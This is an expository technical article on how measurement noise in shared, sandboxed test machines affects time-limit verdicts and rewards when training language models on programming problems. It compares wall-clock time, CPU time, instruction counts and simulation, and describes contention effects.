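# Timing noise in parallel sandboxed execution during reinforcement learning on code

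## How a program's running time decides its reward

Reinforcement learning on code trains a language model to write better programs. The model attempts a programming problem, a computer runs the attempt against a set of tests, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Many of the problems come from programming contests, where each problem has limits on input size and running time. A contest's online judge, the system that runs submissions on hidden tests, rejects a program that finds the right answer too late. Developers who train models on such problems have mostly kept that rule. The reward therefore depends partly on measured running time, which varies from run to run on a busy machine even when the program stays the same.

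### From answer to verdict

Training starts from a rollout, one complete answer sampled from the model, usually containing some reasoning followed by a program. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, a parser takes the last block of Python code in the answer and passes it to a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that runs untrusted programs with limited time, memory and access. The one in Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) supports 36 programming languages and blocks programs from accessing outside files and the network.

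The sandbox runs the program on the tests. For a contest-style problem, each test consists of input text and the expected output, which the sandbox compares with what the program prints. For a problem that asks for a single function, each test is an assertion about the function's return value. The sandbox also times each run, counting either real time or only the time a processor spent on the program. Each run ends with the right output, a wrong output, a crash, or a breach of the time or memory limit.

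The last step combines the outcomes of all the tests into one reward. Meta's *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for research on code, counts a solution as correct only if it passes all unit tests within the time and memory limits. *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on training models to refine their own contest solutions, describes this pass-or-fail reward as standard, with a value of 1 if every test succeeds and 0 otherwise. A program that finishes late on one test among dozens therefore gets 0, the same reward as a program that prints wrong output.

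Some reward rules give partial credit. *RefineRL* compares the standard all-or-nothing reward with two that depend on how many tests a program passes before its first failure. If a program passes ten of twenty tests and times out on the eleventh, the linear version gives 0.5 and the squared version, which *RefineRL* proposes, gives 0.25. Partial credit reduces the reward lost to a single timeout, but it also rewards slow algorithms. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe a brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests before timing out, and so earned more than a flawed attempt that was closer to the proper solution. Across three base models, they found no reliable gain from rewarding programs by the share of tests passed. The all-or-nothing rule remains the norm, and timing matters most under it.

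### Why there is a limit at all

Tests need a time limit because some programs never finish. A model in training writes many loops whose exit condition is never met, and without a limit, each would occupy a processor forever. The limit also caps the time spent on programs that would eventually finish. With 35 tests and a limit of ten seconds each, a program can occupy a processor for at most 350 seconds.

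The limit can be generous for these two purposes. Li and colleagues allow three times the running time of a reference solution, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. They chose this range to avoid cutting off correct but slow programs or waiting too long for hopeless ones.

Contests also use the time limit to reject inefficient algorithms. For example, one problem in the online archive CSES gives a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers and asks for the number of distinct values, with a limit of 1.00 second. The obvious program compares each number with every earlier one. If all the values differ, a list of length n takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. This growth is written O(n²), and it means that doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. Wang and Liu's solution in *CSES*, a page on this problem, sorts the list first, which puts equal values next to each other so that a single pass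 can count the distinct ones. Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps, which grows only a little faster than the length of the list.

The USACO Guide, a training site for contest programmers, conservatively estimates that a judge runs 100 million operations per second, and perhaps 500 million for efficient code. At the lower speed, with one operation per step, the two programs compare roughly as follows.

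| Length of list | Compare all pairs, O(n²) | Sort first, O(n log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,000 steps, 0.005 s | 10,000 steps, 0.0001 s |
| 200,000 | 20 billion steps, 200 s | 3.5 million steps, 0.035 s |

On the long list, the sorting program takes a little over a thirtieth of the one-second limit, while the pairwise program takes 200 times the limit. No plausible timing error would change either result. A 30-second limit would still fail only the pairwise program, even on a machine five times as fast. On the short list, both programs pass easily.

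A time limit selects for efficiency only if some of the tests are large. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes an early contest-solving system from DeepMind, reported a 46% rate of "slow positives", correct but slow solutions that its evaluation accepted because it lacked long test cases.

The size of the tests also affects what a model learns. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained separate copies of a model on the same problems and varied only which tests counted toward the reward. One copy had to pass only tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, others had higher cut-offs, and the strictest had to pass every test. They then evaluated every copy on full test suites. Copies trained with stricter rewards hit time and memory limits less often, but on hard problems wrong answers and crashes replaced those failures,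 and the share of problems solved hardly changed. Adding more small tests did not help. After training on a set with many tests but few large ones, 28.9% of attempts at hard problems failed on resource limits, compared with 15.8% for a set with fewer tests and a wider range of input sizes.

### When the measurement decides

The pairwise and sorting programs have running times far from the limit, on opposite sides of it. But suppose a program takes 0.97 seconds on its heaviest test on a quiet machine, and the limit is 1.00 second. It passes, but a 50-millisecond delay unrelated to the code would raise its time to 1.02 seconds and reduce its reward to zero. Such a program is a borderline solution, meaning its running time on at least one test is close enough to the limit for measurement noise to determine whether it passes.

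Noise can produce two kinds of wrong verdict. A false timeout is a time-limit verdict on a correct program that would have met the limit under the intended conditions. A false pass is an accepted verdict on a program that is too slow or wrong under those conditions. False passes include programs that meet the limit only because the machine happened to be fast, as well as AlphaCode's slow positives, which more accurate timing would not have caught.

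Both definitions depend on the phrase "intended conditions". In a contest, these are the judge's own machine and settings, but in training they are whatever conditions the developers had in mind when they chose the time limit, which can be hard to determine.

Most timeouts are probably correct, though the evidence is indirect. When Zheng and colleagues reran programs that had exceeded a resource limit, with a hundred times the time budget, only 16% to 40% passed the full test suite. The others were still too slow or had bugs that the timeout had hidden. Passing with the larger budget doesn't show that the original timeout was wrong, since a program that needs anything like that much extra time is slow.

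### From reward to update

A reward of 1 or 0 has no effect on the model until a training method converts it into a change of the model's parameters. A common choice is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model answers the same problem several times, and the method scores each answer against the rest of that group. The score is the advantage:

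A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's own reward. Training makes every token of the answer, including the reasoning, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If one of the passing programs falsely times out instead, its advantage becomes negative, and the lower mean reward also changes the advantages of the other fifteen.

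If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore look for problems of medium difficulty. *Rufus-Air* drops any problem that the starting model solves in all four attempts.

Some versions of the method do not divide by the group's standard deviation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) only subtract the group mean, partly because of timing noise. If a single timing fluctuation creates the only difference in reward within a group, dividing by the small standard deviation would magnify that difference.

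### Time as a limit and time as a score

That concern arose because Chambon and colleagues were using running time for more than enforcing a limit. Under an ordinary time limit, a correct program earns the same reward whether it finishes in 0.1 seconds or 0.9. To train a model to write fast code, developers can instead give faster correct programs a higher reward.

A graded reward is much more sensitive to timing noise than a pass/fail limit. If the limit is two seconds, a 50-millisecond delay changes the result only for the few programs that would otherwise finish less than 50 milliseconds before it. Under a graded reward, the delay can affect any program's score, because every measured duration feeds into it. Tests are also often very short. In the contest problems that Chambon and colleagues started from, a run lasted 0.088 seconds on average, so the same delay would make a typical run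 appear to take over 50% longer. They cite earlier work in which identical code appeared to run 1.91 times faster than itself.

GRPO amplifies timing noise because it divides reward differences within a group by their standard deviation. If 16 correct programs are equally fast, a pass/fail reward gives them all 1, so their advantages are zero and the group doesn't update the policy. A speed reward gives them slightly different scores because of timing noise, and the division makes those differences as large as the ones that real differences in speed would produce.

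Chambon and colleagues found that simply giving higher rewards for shorter running times on the original tests barely improved the model. Depending on how they scaled the reward, 18.0% or 18.9% of its answers were both correct and in the faster half of human solutions, compared with 18.0% when they trained on correctness alone. The share reached 31.3% only after they wrote larger tests, moved execution to calibrated machines and ranked each program against human solutions.

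A hard time limit is robust to timing noise because it is generous, so it is not always the safer choice. If developers tighten it until it works as a speed test, many programs run close to the limit, and each additional test is another chance for noise to push them over it. Chambon and colleagues simulated pairs of programs in which one was about 20% slower than the other, with short tests and a random delay added to each run. A time limit picked the faster program barely more often than chance, even when they chose the limit with hindsight. Picking the program that was faster on more of the individual tests worked clearly better, because the delays partly cancel out.

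### Why the runs share machines

There are too many test runs to give each program a quiet machine to itself, which would make the noise easier to control. Li and colleagues use 64 problems and 16 rollouts per problem for each update of the model, which makes 1,024 programs. At about 35 tests per problem, the average that Chambon and colleagues give for the benchmark LiveCodeBench, each update requires about 36,000 test runs. Even at 0.088 seconds per run, one processor running them one after another would need 53 minutes per update. Over the 768 updates of training, this would take about four weeks, not counting programs that ran until they timed out.

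Developers therefore run the tests in parallel. The Hunyuan sandbox handles more than 1,000 executions at once on a cluster of processors, and *CWM* describes an internal service that spreads tests over remote machines.

The largest recent figures come from Amazon. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that supplies sandboxes to training jobs. Between 3 and 17 October 2026, the service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. The tasks were repairs to whole software repositories, so each sandbox did more than run one contest program, but the pressure on shared machines is of the same kind. Demand was very uneven. When two runs started together, requests reached 132 in one second, against an average of 1.8 per second in that group of runs. In a later expansion, the service had 11,858 sandboxes open at once, each with only a tenth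 of a virtual processor. Sandboxes in the training runs normally had two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, and Yan and colleagues calculate that one of their 96-processor machines has enough memory for 21 of them.

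## What wall-clock time, CPU time and instruction counts measure

Wall-clock time is the real time between the start and end of a run, including waiting. CPU time is the time a processor core spends executing the program. A program that gets only a tenth of a processor needs at least ten seconds of wall-clock time to do one second of computing, so it fails a two-second limit on wall-clock time but passes the same limit on CPU time. Some contests and research projects instead use the number of instructions the processor executes as their main measure.

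### Where the timer starts and stops

A measured duration depends on which steps fall between the two readings of the timer. Running a program on a test usually involves these steps:

1. A supervisor, the program in charge of the sandbox, sets up the isolated environment.
2. A compiler translates the program, if its language needs one.
3. The operating system creates a process and loads the program into it.
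4. For a language such as Python, the interpreter starts and imports libraries.
5. The program reads the input, computes and prints its output.
6. The process ends, and the operating system wakes the supervisor.
7. The supervisor records that the run is over.

The algorithm affects only the fifth step. Starting Python typically takes a few hundredths of a second, which hardly matters under a ten-second limit but is a large part of the 0.088 seconds that Chambon and colleagues measured for an average run.

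Online judges usually exclude compilation from the measured time. According to Kattis' help page for contestants, *How judging is done*, the judge compiles a submission once, runs it as a new process for each test and applies the time limit to each test separately. The time measured for each test therefore includes starting the process and, for Python, the interpreter.

Chambon and colleagues first ran programs in a local sandbox, on the same machines that ran the model during training. The sandbox compiled each Python program once, then ran all its tests in turn in a single process. It timed each test separately, excluding compilation and sandbox startup. They considered this good enough for pass-or-fail rewards, but described three weaknesses that make it poorly suited to measuring speed.

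The timer recorded wall-clock time on the training machine, so a test took longer whenever the model or another job occupied the cores. Reusing one process also let earlier tests affect later ones. For example, imported libraries stay in memory, so only the first test's time includes loading them. A program that stores results in a global table can also reuse those results on the next test.

The third weakness was in how the sandbox detected timeouts. A parent process waited for the runner's responses, and on a crowded machine the parent also has to wait for a core, so it may register late that a program has finished and the run can look too long. The opposite error can occur in tabox, a sandbox library written in Rust, where a separate thread sleeps for the length of the wall-clock limit and then kills the program. The operating system may wake that thread late, so a program can run past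 the limit and still finish.

### Wall-clock time

To measure wall-clock time, the supervisor reads a clock before and after the run and subtracts. The computer's ordinary clock is a bad choice because it can jump when the machine synchronizes with a time server. *Reliable benchmarking* (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2017) requires a measurement that neither such adjustments nor daylight-saving changes can affect. Linux provides a monotonic clock, which only moves forward and is unaffected by changes to the date and time.

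Wall-clock time includes everything that happens between two clock readings: computing, waiting for a core, waiting for the disk and sleeping. It is the right measure for some contests. CodeCup, where programs play games against each other, limits the wall-clock time a program spends choosing a move and does not specifically look at CPU time.

Wall-clock time doesn't measure how much computing a program did. A slow program that divides its work evenly among four free cores finishes in about a quarter of the time without a better algorithm. A judge that limits wall-clock time therefore also has to control the number of threads or cores. Isolate, a sandbox for programming contests, allows a submission only one process or thread by default.

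### CPU time

The Linux kernel keeps a running total of CPU time for each process. The total grows only while the process is running on a core, so it excludes time the process spends sleeping, waiting for the disk, or waiting while another program uses the core. After the process ends, the supervisor can read the total with the getrusage system call, which splits it into user time, spent in the program's own code, and system time, spent in the kernel on the program's behalf, for example to read input.

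The kernel can also enforce a CPU time limit through RLIMIT_CPU. When a process reaches the limit, the kernel sends it a signal that ends it by default. RLIMIT_CPU accepts only whole seconds, so for a limit of 1.5 seconds, the supervisor has to set it to two and compare the process's final CPU time with 1.5.

A program can't get around a CPU-time limit by using several threads, because the kernel adds up the CPU time of all threads in a process. As Kattis tells contestants, a program with more threads reaches the limit sooner.

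The CPU time of child processes is harder to count. RLIMIT_CPU applies to each process separately, and a new child starts from zero. The getrusage call can report children's CPU time, but only for children that have ended and whose parent has collected their exit status. A program could therefore pass its slow part to a child that the supervisor's total leaves out. Beyer and colleagues require the total to include all descendants, and they require the supervisor to terminate them all at the end, since a leftover process would keep using the processor during later measurements.

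Linux control groups measure and limit the resource use of a set of processes together. Each group's cpu.stat file contains the group's total CPU time. UT Austin's lecture slides *Sandbox mechanics* illustrate the difference from wall-clock time with a job that has been running for 10 seconds but has used only 5 seconds of CPU time.

Control groups can also make a program wait. In the slides' example, a group may use 100,000 microseconds of CPU time in every period of 100,000 microseconds, or one full core. With a quota of 10,000 microseconds, a busy program would run for a tenth of each period and then pause until the next one begins. This pausing, called throttling, lengthens wall-clock time but adds nothing to CPU time, and cpu.stat reports how long it lasted.

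### Why contest sandboxes set two limits

A CPU-time limit alone would never stop a program that sleeps or waits for input that doesn't arrive. Isolate therefore offers both CPU-time and wall-clock limits. Its manual recommends CPU time as the main limit, with a much higher wall-clock limit as a precaution against sleeping programs.

Suppose the limits are 2 seconds of CPU time and 10 seconds of wall-clock time. A program that needs 1.5 seconds of CPU time but has a core only half the time finishes after 3 seconds and passes. It would have failed under a wall-clock limit of 2 seconds. A program that loops forever on a free core reaches the CPU limit after 2 seconds, and one that sleeps forever reaches the wall-clock limit after 10.

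The looser limit can still produce a false timeout if the machine is crowded enough. On a tenth of a core, the same 1.5 seconds of computing would take 15 seconds, and the supervisor would kill the program after 10. The wall-clock limit has to allow for the smallest share of a core that a correct program may get.

Even when a sandbox limits both CPU time and wall-clock time, the CPU limit may never take effect. An example in Google's documentation for its Sandbox2 library allows 300 seconds of CPU time but only 120 seconds of wall-clock time. A program with one thread can't use 300 seconds of CPU time in 120 seconds, so it can only reach the wall-clock limit. Someone who copied these proportions into a code-training sandbox would in effect limit only wall-clock time for single-threaded programs.

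After each run, Isolate can record wall-clock time, CPU time, how often the kernel took the core away from the program, and how often the program gave it up voluntarily. If wall-clock time is far above CPU time and most of the interruptions were forced, other programs were probably competing for the core. Mostly voluntary interruptions suggest that the program was sleeping or waiting for data.

### Slowdowns that remain in CPU time

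It is a common belief that CPU time removes the effects of a busy machine. It removes the time a program spends waiting for a core, but a program can also run more slowly while it has one. Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *COFFE*, a benchmark for the efficiency of generated code, give the textbook formula:

CPU time = instructions × cycles per instruction × seconds per cycle

CPU time is the number of instructions executed, multiplied by the average number of cycles per instruction and the duration of a cycle, which is one tick of the processor's clock. The program and its input largely determine the instruction count, but the other two factors depend on the machine and on what else it is doing.

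*Virtual Time Measurement in Programming Contests* (Dietrich and Kostka, 2025) reports measurements of a simple copying command that fit the formula well. The command executed 1.40 billion instructions at about 1.47 cycles each, on a processor running at 2.16 billion cycles per second. Multiplying instructions by cycles per instruction and dividing by the clock speed gives about 0.96 seconds. If other programs raised the number of cycles per instruction by 10%, the same work would take 1.05 seconds of CPU time and exceed a one-second limit, even if the command never waited for a core.

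Programs on neighboring cores can raise a program's CPU time. Cores often share a cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. When a neighbor fills it, the program has to fetch its data from main memory, which takes much longer, and the kernel counts the delay as CPU time because the program still occupies its core. Programs also compete for memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move to and from main memory. On many processors, each physical core also has two hardware threads, which the operating system treats as separate cores. The threads share the core's execution units, so a program on one slows down a program on the other.

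Beyer and colleagues say that the effect of other threads on both CPU time and wall-clock time depends on what those threads are doing and exactly when they do it, and that no one can guarantee an upper bound on its size. They recommend giving each run a fixed set of cores, as far from other runs' cores as the hardware allows, and memory attached directly to its own cores.

The last factor in the formula changes with the clock frequency. Processors lower the frequency to save power or limit heat, and raise it when few cores are busy. The documentation of CMS, a contest management system, warns that running programs under Isolate is not enough for consistent results, since power management can change execution times unpredictably. Isolate's manual recommends turning off frequency scaling and possibly frequency boosts, and keeping each program on one core. If the kernel moves a program to another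 core, the program has to reload the data that was in its old core's cache.

In a virtual machine, CPU time can include time spent waiting for a core. The host may pause the whole virtual machine to run another one. Unless the host reports this lost time, the kernel inside the virtual machine can count the pause as CPU time for whichever program was running.

*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan et al., 2023) reports that the CPU times recorded in CodeNet, a large archive of contest submissions, are inconsistent. In one case, two submissions of the same C++ program in the same environment had CPU times that differed by a factor of 2.44.

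Their own measurements on real hardware were noisy too. They timed 500 pairs of programs in which the "slow" and "fast" versions were identical, using the benchmarking tool Hyperfine. The average speedup should have been 1, but it was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Some of that excess comes from averaging ratios. If noise makes the "fast" version look 1.5 times as fast in half the pairs and 1.5 times as slow in the rest, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.67, and their average is 1.08.

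The 1.91-fold speedup that Chambon and colleagues cite also comes from this test. It describes only the 5% of pairs with the largest apparent gains, so it shows how misleading an unlucky comparison can be rather than the usual size of the error. Peng and colleagues cite it as the most that two measurements can differ, but the test doesn't establish that either.

Better timers can reduce some of the noise. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models understand the time and memory needs of code, labels almost 1.2 million solutions by running them and inferring how these needs grow. According to Chambon and colleagues, its sandbox uses a refined clock and tries to control competition for the processor. They point out that this labeling was an offline job, in which running programs could be the machine's main work. During training, the model and its coordinating software run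 on the same machine and can disturb the measured times even if the sandbox is stable.

### Counting instructions

The first factor in the formula is the only one that other programs barely affect. Modern processors have built-in counters for events such as executed instructions, and Linux makes them available through an interface called perf.

The Polish Olympiad in Informatics has judged submissions by instruction count since the 2011/2012 school year. Dietrich and Kostka describe its current sandbox, sio2jail. It starts counting when the submitted program begins to execute, and it counts only the program's own instructions, not those the kernel executes for it. The time limit is a set number of instructions, and the kernel notifies the sandbox when the count passes it. To express counts in seconds, the organizers scaled them with a test program that ran for exactly one second on a reference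 machine.

Counting instructions solves a problem that code training shares with programming contests. Dietrich and Kostka say ordinary timing is accurate to within a few percent only if each judging machine runs one program at a time, which leaves most of its cores idle. With instruction counts, the organizers can judge on all cores at once, and rerunning a borderline solution gives the same verdict.

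Peng and colleagues ran reference solutions from four sets of programming problems 12 times each to measure how much execution time and instruction counts vary. After they dropped the highest and lowest values, the standard deviation was between 2.37% and 5.65% of the mean for execution time and between 0.003% and 0.005% for instruction counts.

At least one project has used instruction counts as a training signal. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that compares these counts between programs in a group, to avoid noise from operating system scheduling. The raw counts varied so widely that they could have made training unstable, so the method uses their logarithms.

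The same program can have different instruction counts on different machines. Dietrich and Kostka report highly consistent counts across hardware, while Peng and colleagues say that counts differ and should only be compared on one machine. Differences in software are a likely reason for the disagreement. The Polish organizers control the environment submissions run in, whereas a Python program also executes the instructions of its interpreter and libraries, which can differ between installations.

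A program can escape an instruction limit by sleeping or getting stuck in a call to the kernel, because the count then stops rising. Dietrich and Kostka therefore say that a separate real-time limit is still necessary. A course judge at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) combines a limit on virtual time, measured on a virtual processor, with a wall-clock limit. A counter attached to one process also misses child processes and extra threads unless the supervisor configures it to include them.

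Cloud providers don't always make the counters available inside virtual machines. Sandboxes may also block the system call that opens them, which UT Austin lists among the calls that untrusted code does not need. If the call is blocked, the supervisor has to open the counter from outside the sandbox.

### Fewer instructions can take longer

The main objection to instruction counts is that they do not always reflect real speed. A program that reads ten million numbers in random order can take several times as long as one that reads them in sequence, because it keeps waiting for main memory, even if both execute about the same number of instructions. Dietrich and Kostka acknowledge that their method treats all memory access as equally fast, which they call "far from the reality".

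Instructions also differ in how long they take and how much work they do. A division usually takes longer than an addition, and a single vector instruction can add several pairs of numbers at once. Counting cycles would capture these differences and the time spent waiting for memory. The Polish organizers considered counting cycles, but chose instructions because the number of cycles per instruction varies between processors, even those from the same manufacturer.

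Instruction counts can correlate highly with measured time across many programs and still predict it poorly for some of them. If running times range from milliseconds to seconds, the correlation can be close to 1 even when some programs take 30% longer than one would predict from their counts. When the Polish organizers rejudged the first stage of their 2008 contest using instruction counts, the results correlated at more than 0.998 with those from ordinary timing. Peng and colleagues found correlations between 0.96 and 1.00 on one machine, but they used the original correctness tests, whose inputs are usually small. Small inputs tend to fit in the cache, so the effects that instruction counts ignore would have been weak.

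A 30% error is usually harmless for a pass-or-fail limit that only has to separate an O(n²) algorithm from an O(n log n) one, and the gain in repeatability is large. The error matters more in a reward for speed, because training that rewards low instruction counts does not discourage scattered memory access. Chambon and colleagues cite the gap between instruction counts and wall-clock time as a reason the counts do not work directly as a reward.

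### Simulating the processor

A simulator can account for the time that memory access takes and still give repeatable results. Shypula and colleagues replaced their real measurements with simulations in gem5, which models a processor's internal workings in software, and configured it as an Intel Skylake processor. The simulated duration of a deterministic program is the same on every run, because other programs on the real machine can slow the simulation but can't change the simulated time.

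Simulation has the drawback of requiring a lot of computing. Shypula and colleagues ran more than 42.8 million simulations to label their dataset. They limited each one to two minutes and left out tests that caused many simulations to exceed the limit. They note that the limit may bring back slight variation, presumably because it applies to the simulator's real running time. A training run that needs tens of thousands of test runs per update would have trouble simulating them all. Shypula and colleagues also restricted the dataset to C++, partly because it works with gem5. The durations are for the simulated Skylake and may differ from those on the machine that a time limit was written for.

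The table shows which disturbances can change wall-clock time, CPU time and instruction counts. Its entries apply to a single-threaded program and a counter that includes only the program's own instructions.

| Disturbance | Wall-clock time | CPU time | Instruction count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a free core | Yes | No | No |
| Throttling | Yes | No | No |
| Sleeping or waiting for the disk | Yes | No | No |
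| Supervisor late to notice the end of the run | Yes | No | No |
| Host pausing the virtual machine | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Competition for caches or memory bandwidth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Busy neighbor on the paired hardware thread | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change in clock frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Move to another core | Yes | Yes | No |
| Different interpreter or library version | Yes | Yes | Yes |

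## How programs running side by side slow each other down

Programs that run at the same time on one machine compete for its cores, caches, memory bandwidth and disk, which engineers call contention. Often contention only makes a run longer, and the program still prints the right output. This is timing noise, and a looser time limit would allow for it. On a badly crowded machine, runs also fail because memory or disk space runs out, or because the supervisor crashes. Extra time doesn't fix these resource failures. The two problems can look alike in a training log, since in both cases a correct program didn't finish.

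### More programs than cores

A core executes one program at a time. When more programs are ready to run than there are cores, the kernel's scheduler lets each one run for a few milliseconds and then switches to another.

Suppose 96 single-threaded programs start together on a machine with 48 cores, and each needs 1.0 second of CPU time. Each program has a core about half the time, so they all finish after about 2.0 seconds of wall-clock time. Each program's CPU time stays close to 1.0 second but rises a little, because another program's data may replace its own in the cache while it waits for a core.

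With a wall-clock limit of 1.5 seconds, all 96 programs would fail, although each would pass if it had a core to itself. The delay is unpredictable only because the load is unpredictable. Test runs tend to arrive in waves as the model finishes batches of answers, so the same program can take 2.0 seconds at the peak of a wave and 1.0 second just after it.

Running all the programs at once doesn't save time. Two batches of 48 would also finish after 2.0 seconds, and each program's measured time would be 1.0 second. Starting more programs than there are cores saves time only if the programs spend much of their time waiting, so that others can use their cores. Contest solutions usually compute from start to finish, but an agent that repairs a software repository waits a long time for the model's next command, which helps explain how the Amazon service that Yan and colleagues describe could give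 each sandbox a tenth of a virtual processor.

A slight overload slows programs unevenly, which the machine's average load doesn't show. With 49 programs on 48 cores, the load is 102% and the average program still gets 98% of a core, but at any moment two programs are sharing one core while the other 47 have one each. The scheduler moves programs around to even this out, but a run that lasts a tenth of a second may end before that happens. One or two programs can therefore take nearly twice as long while the rest are unaffected.

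### Quotas that pause a program

Operators can stop one sandbox from crowding out the others by giving each a processor quota. Throttling then pauses any sandbox that uses up its quota, even if other cores are idle.

Take a quota of 50 milliseconds of CPU time per 100-millisecond period, and a program that needs 1.0 second of CPU time. The program runs for 50 milliseconds, pauses for 50, and so on. It needs 20 bursts of computing, and only the first 19 have a pause after them:

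19 × 100 ms + 50 ms = 1,950 ms

The program therefore ends after about 1.95 seconds. If it starts partway through a period, it can finish up to 50 milliseconds sooner, so repeated runs would take between 1.90 and 1.95 seconds. For a program this long, the quota has much the same effect as halving the processor's speed.

Under this quota, a 2% increase in the CPU time a short program needs can double its wall-clock time. A program that needs 50 milliseconds of CPU time can finish in 50 milliseconds without a pause, but one that needs 51 has to wait for the next period and finishes after 101. A run of 88 milliseconds, the average for the original contest tests in the data of Chambon and colleagues, would take 138 milliseconds.

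All of a sandbox's threads also share one quota. Four threads running on four cores use up a 50-millisecond quota in 12.5 milliseconds, and then all of them stop for the remaining 87.5 milliseconds of the period. This can happen even if the solution's code doesn't explicitly use threads, because some numerical libraries start one thread for every core they detect on the machine.

If a sandbox runs several tests in a row, an earlier test can use up quota that the next one needs. Suppose the first test uses 45 of the 50 milliseconds allowed in a period and the second starts right away. The second test runs for 5 milliseconds and then pauses. It would have run without a pause if it had come first, so the same program on the same input can take a different amount of time depending on the order of the tests.

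Throttling can also affect the process that coordinates the work. METR's *Runbook*, an operations guide from an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a process that sent requests to models and read their replies. When this process was short of processor time, it read replies too slowly and recorded timeouts for requests that the servers had logged as complete. In one large evaluation, 25% of about 297,000 model calls failed this way, and the problem went unnoticed for about 10 hours on three occasions. Bursts of sandbox start-ups could trigger the problem.

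These were model calls rather than test runs, but a supervisor waiting for test results is vulnerable to the same problem. The episodes typically ended when memory filled up and the kernel killed the process, and after a clean restart the cycle began again. METR now treats the percentage of throttled scheduler periods as the main warning sign, with a default alarm at 60% for ten minutes.

### Neighbors on the same processor

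Programs can still slow each other down when each has its own core and no quota, because cores share some hardware. Beyer and colleagues measured the effects of this sharing while developing BenchExec, their tool for reliable benchmarking.

They used an otherwise idle machine with two Intel Xeon processors, each with eight physical cores and two hardware threads per core. The workload was CPAchecker, a Java tool that tries to prove properties of C programs. They ran it on 4,011 programs, limited each run to one hardware thread and 4 GB of memory, and added up the CPU time for the 2,414 programs it could solve. Then they varied the number of simultaneous runs and where on the machine each one ran. The hours in the table are rounded, but the percentages are calculated from the exact times.

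| Change in Beyer and colleagues' experiment | Total CPU time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs on one physical core instead of two | 16 h to 25 h | 53% |
| Eight busy cores on a processor instead of one, fixed clock | 16 h to 20 h | 22% |
| Eight busy cores instead of one, variable clock | 13 h to 18 h | 39% |
| All 16 cores busy, using the other processor's memory instead of their own | 23 h to 24 h | 6.8% |
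| Both processors fully busy instead of one | 20 h to 22 h | 14% |

The largest slowdown came from placing two runs on the two hardware threads of one core. Two runs side by side took about 1.53 times as long as one run alone. Running them one after the other would have taken twice as long, so the core did about 30% more work per hour, which gives operators a reason to accept the slowdown. But a one-second program run under a time limit takes 1.0 or 1.5 seconds depending on whether the neighboring thread is busy. Cloud providers often rent out single hardware threads as virtual processors, so two sandboxes with one virtual processor each may share a physical core.

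Competition for the shared cache and memory connection grew by about 3 percentage points for each additional busy core. Beyer and colleagues attribute this linear growth to the processor dividing its cache and memory bandwidth equally among the active cores.

With frequency boost on, the processor's clock also slowed, from 3.4 GHz with one core busy to 3.0 GHz with all eight busy. The lower frequency alone would lengthen a run by 13%. Compounded with the 22% slowdown from cache and memory, that gives 38%, almost exactly the measured 39%, so the two effects seem to multiply. Turning the boost off makes durations steadier but longer. With eight busy cores, the same work took 20 hours instead of 18.

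In the experiment in the last row of the table, some runs took almost twice the CPU time when both processors were busy, while others didn't change at all, and nobody has explained why. The processors had separate caches and memory, so work on one should hardly have affected the other. Beyer and colleagues checked for remote memory access, disk traffic and overheating, and found no cause. The effect did not appear on two machines with AMD processors, or on the same Intel machine when it ran a calculator program that computed digits of π in less than a megabyte of memory. Data sheets don't list such effects, so an operator has to measure them.

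Unlike a typical contest solution, CPAchecker can run for up to 15 minutes and use gigabytes of memory, and Beyer and colleagues warn that the sizes of these effects don't carry over to other tools or machines. A solution whose data fits in its core's own cache would probably behave more like the calculator, slowing down mainly when the core's other hardware thread is busy or the clock speed drops. A solution that accesses scattered entries in a table of several hundred megabytes could slow down more than CPAchecker did.

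Contention slows some programs more than others, which causes more trouble than the average slowdown. Two solutions that take equally long on an idle machine can have very different running times on a busy one, with the solution that uses more memory taking longer. If contention instead made every program 30% slower, a 30% longer time limit would restore the original verdicts.

### Disks and bursts of start-ups

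Most contest solutions read a small input, compute and print, so they barely use the disk. Many of their sandboxes are containers, which are groups of processes that use the host's kernel but have their own view of its files, processes and network. Setting up a container, however, takes work in the kernel and often on the disk, and each setup is slower when many are requested at once.

*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured how fast a machine with 16 cores could create and destroy containers. An ordinary container took 1.01 seconds from setup to removal when containers were run one at a time. With up to ten in progress at once, the machine never exceeded 2.6 containers per second. At that rate, each of ten simultaneous containers takes almost four seconds. If the timer starts before the sandbox is ready, starting many containers at once adds seconds to a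 program's measured time before the program begins to run.

The disk matters more for tasks on whole repositories, because each environment needs its own copy of the code and its libraries. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares Docker containers with a lighter sandbox that unpacks each environment from a compressed archive. It reports times for increasing numbers of environments on one machine, averaged over the first five training steps.

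| Sandbox | Environments at once | Preparation | Whole rollout | Computing the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sandbox | 128 | 20 s | 236 s | 8.5 s |
| Light sandbox | 256 | 116 s | 551 s | 24.2 s |
| Docker | 128 | 87 s | 361 s | 16.3 s |
| Docker | 256 | 124 s | 431 s | 17.2 s |

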